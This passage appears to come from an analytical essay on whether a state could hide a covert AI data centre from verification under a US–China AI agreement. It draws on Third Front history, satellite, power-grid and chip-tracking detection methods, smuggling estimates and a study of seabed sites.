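Digging caused most of the delay at Fuling, where the reactor was still unfinished after more than 15 years. Digging would also delay a data centre in a similar cave, but the chips would not be old when it opened, because builders install them last. If a state digs for five years and buys its chips in the fifth, they are new when the site opens.

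The halls themselves might become outdated. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, and a cave designed for air-cooled machines might need new pipes and a larger power supply before it could run those chips.

The argument also depends on the project being able to buy chips when the cave is finished. Under an agreement like *Plan A*, the United States and China would send every new chip to a monitored data centre, so a covert project would have to obtain its chips before the deal began and store them until the cave was ready. After four years, new chips would be between 3.2 and 6.6 times as efficient as the stored ones, at the two rates above. If the world's stock had also doubled, the project's share would have halved to 0.125 per cent. Slow tunnelling would therefore do little harm while the project could still buy new chips, but could do a great deal after an agreement cut off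 the supply.

### What an outsider could learn

The four facts that China hid about its factories apply to a data centre too. Location is the hardest to hide if the site is large, because builders have to clear land, bring in hundreds of megawatts and install cooling. American interpreters used 1965 film and a vague tip to find a modest machine works near Peng Hsien before it was finished. A small site is easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a cluster of that size if it already had the chips.

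A site's function is easier to disguise. According to Scher and Thiergart, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one and may not distinguish it from a factory. Cooling equipment could be the best clue. American photo interpreters had the same difficulty with the truck works at Shiyan.

It may be easier to judge whether a hidden computing site is operating than it was at Heping, where the Defense Intelligence Agency missed the start of production. AI chips tend to run day and night, so their heat and power use stay fairly steady. An analyst with regular thermal images or electricity data could learn more than from the outside of a hall alone, although steady heat would show only that something inside was running.

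A hidden data centre's output is the hardest thing to verify. An analyst who knew the capacity and running time of the Heping plant could estimate how much uranium it had produced. The number of chips in a data centre gives a rough limit on how much computing it can do in a month, but not on what it produces, because better methods get more from the same chips. Even an inspector inside could not see whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one.

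Scher and Thiergart spend much of their report on this problem. In one method, the operator would keep a detailed log of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. They think the method would take one to five years to develop. It would also require a government to expose some of its most sensitive code, so the two sides would first have to agree on machines that neither could use to steal the code.

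### Ways to find a hidden site

Scher and Thiergart rate many of the possible detection methods "High" for feasibility and estimate that they could be ready in less than a year. These include visible and infrared satellite images, informants, inspectors who count chips, and a register of chip owners. A "High" rating means that no major technical obstacle prevents the method from being set up, not that it would often find a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they say they have low confidence in most of these ratings.

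| Method | What it could reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light satellite images | Construction of data centres, chip plants and power supplies | An AI data centre may look like any other large building |
| Infrared satellite images | A building that stays at a steady temperature all day | Nearby heated buildings can confuse the picture |
| Power-grid analysis | Large, unexplained use of electricity | A small site uses too little to stand out |
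| Informants | What workers, suppliers and officials know | Somebody has to be willing and able to talk |
| Inspections | The number and type of chips at a site | Inspectors need to know of the site and get in |
| Chip tracking | Where chips go after they leave the factory | Nobody has a complete record of chips already sold |

Researchers studying the Guangyuan reactor ran into that limit with infrared images. Sharper thermal images would help with it, but they would not help determine what a warm building was for.

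Power-grid analysis works best on the largest sites. A 650-megawatt project would need the output of a substantial power station, and somebody would have to account for that electricity. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They also note that some naval reactors can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. That would be enough for a 62-megawatt project, so a state might be able to power one without using the public grid.

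Some instruments can detect underground construction, but they may not show whether a tunnel is for computers or something else. American interpreters had the same trouble telling what the caves in Gansu were for.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistle-blower programmes and interviews to be effective. The Third Front suggests that a secret data centre would have many potential informants, but few could reach a foreigner. An agreement that let inspectors interview staff in private could change that, if the staff believed their families would be safe.

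None of these methods has to be sufficient on its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite images as one independent check among several. The CIA's search near Peng Hsien likewise combined a tip with satellite film.

### Why follow the chips instead?

Scher and Thiergart would use all these methods but rely most on tracking chips. They doubt that searching for buildings would be reliable, because a state may not need one large building. Developers can already train a model across several data centres, as Google did with its Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100 chips spread across 20 sites. They suppose for illustration that this might cost 30 per cent more than a single site, which a determined government could afford.

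Dispersal like that required by the siting rule would be less of a handicap for data centres than it was at Shiyan, because they exchange data over cables instead of moving engines and axles by road. However, there is still limited evidence that training works over slow connections. Covenant-72B, a recent model trained this way, used only 20 groups of chips, and a frontier project might need thousands. Dispersal would also mean more sites, staff and deliveries, each of which would increase the chance of detection.

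Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. More than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would spend most of their time on computing that the agreement doesn't cover. Some data centres run classified government networks, and no government would want foreign inspectors there. Inspectors could instead watch the few plants that make AI chips and follow each chip from there.

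The easiest version of chip tracking relies on paperwork, random checks and cameras. A later version would have the chips prove where they are, for example by answering signals from several servers, since a chip's distance from each server limits how quickly its reply can arrive. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years. They doubt that current chips can keep a digital key secret from the state that owns them, which this version would require.

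So far, governments have not tracked chips well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of that median, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025), from an American security think tank, gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

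The median of 660,000 is larger than the whole covert project in the *Plan A* branch. Many of the smuggled chips probably went to companies that wanted them for ordinary business, so this does not mean China already has such a project. American export controls were also much weaker than the proposed system, which would include inspections in China. The smuggling matters mainly because a tracking system has to begin with a count of existing chips, and a seller's records may show that a chip went to a customer in another country when it is in China.

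### A test on the seabed

Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a frontier model with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the sea floor, one suggested hiding place. They found that power and cooling would not be the main problems, because existing submarine cables carry more than the 150 to 200 megawatts required and seawater removes heat well.

Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half-hour. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, by unplugging a part or cleaning a fibre cable, but they would have to raise a sealed steel capsule to do that. A state could install many spares, but that would take a lot of money and time.

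The capsules used so far also draw far less power than a frontier training run needs. Microsoft's best-known trial used 240 kilowatts and no AI chips. A partly submerged data centre off Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, about one sixty-fifth of the low estimate for such a run.

A working site on the seabed would be difficult to detect. Except in shallow, calm water, its waste heat would disperse before reaching the surface, and Landsat's thermal images are too coarse to show a small warm patch. Underwater microphones can pick up the steady hum of transformers, but Teague and colleagues think the microphones would probably have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which would usually put them in the other state's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch, so a recording alone would not identify a data centre.

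Construction would be far more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables needed. Few shipyards can build large numbers of pressure-proof capsules, and those shipyards are easy to photograph. Repairs would repeatedly bring ships back to the same place. The Third Front had a similar problem with its railways.

Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely choice than a mine, a cave or an ordinary industrial building on land. They think an ordinary building would be the easiest of these to conceal during construction, because its deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Tomlinson made a similar point in 1967 about American titanium producers in old steel mills. Teague's study therefore gives little reassurance about hiding places on land.

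### How much could stay hidden?

The most optimistic view comes from people close to *Plan A*. *Plan A* estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most of these chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the records of companies such as Nvidia would lead to the others. A covert project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the plan for a podcast, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up.

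These figures are not independent, because both accounts describe the same plan and the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten wrote some of its text. The team behind the supplement is more cautious than either account. It has said that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. One member is very confident that no covert project exists by 2040 in the scenario, because they assume new technology such as lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing secrets. Without that technology, the same member is less sure, but still thinks the other side would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents.

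Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about finding buildings. They think secret data centres would probably be too easy to build, or AI chips too easy to hide among other computers, for searches to be the main safeguard. They make a partial exception for sites with more than 50,000 chips, which would draw about 65 megawatts at H100 efficiency. Yet they believe many AI agreements could be verified if governments wanted it enough. So they could accept that nearly all chips are traceable while doubting that anyone would find the building that held the rest.

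The more serious disagreement is over what a small share of the world's computing could achieve. *Plan A* argues that a covert project would fall behind because everyone else would have hundreds of times more computing. It expects new methods to leak to the covert project, so it would restrict progress in methods while letting the number of monitored chips grow. This argument is good if the danger lies in one country getting ahead, but weaker if a fixed amount of computing is enough to build a dangerous system. At H100 efficiency, 0.25 per cent of the world's computing in 2029 would use more than twice the power of the leading AI supercomputer of early 2025. Astral Codex Ten partly accepts this point, warning that an agreement could not work once a few scattered supercomputers were enough to train a dangerous AI. The same hidden chips would also matter more under a treaty that shut down most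 AI computing, since there would be no large legal fleet of chips to outpace them.

The Third Front's record supports the optimists more on finding sites than on proving what they are for. American analysts found many large sites while China was still building them, but often could not tell what a site was for or whether it was running. The supplement's estimate is about avoiding "unambiguous evidence", a higher standard than finding a suspicious building. An American government could have a clear picture of a new hall beside a Chinese river and still be unable to show that it contained AI chips. Unless the agreement let inspectors go inside, the dispute could last for years, and the chips could be running throughout.
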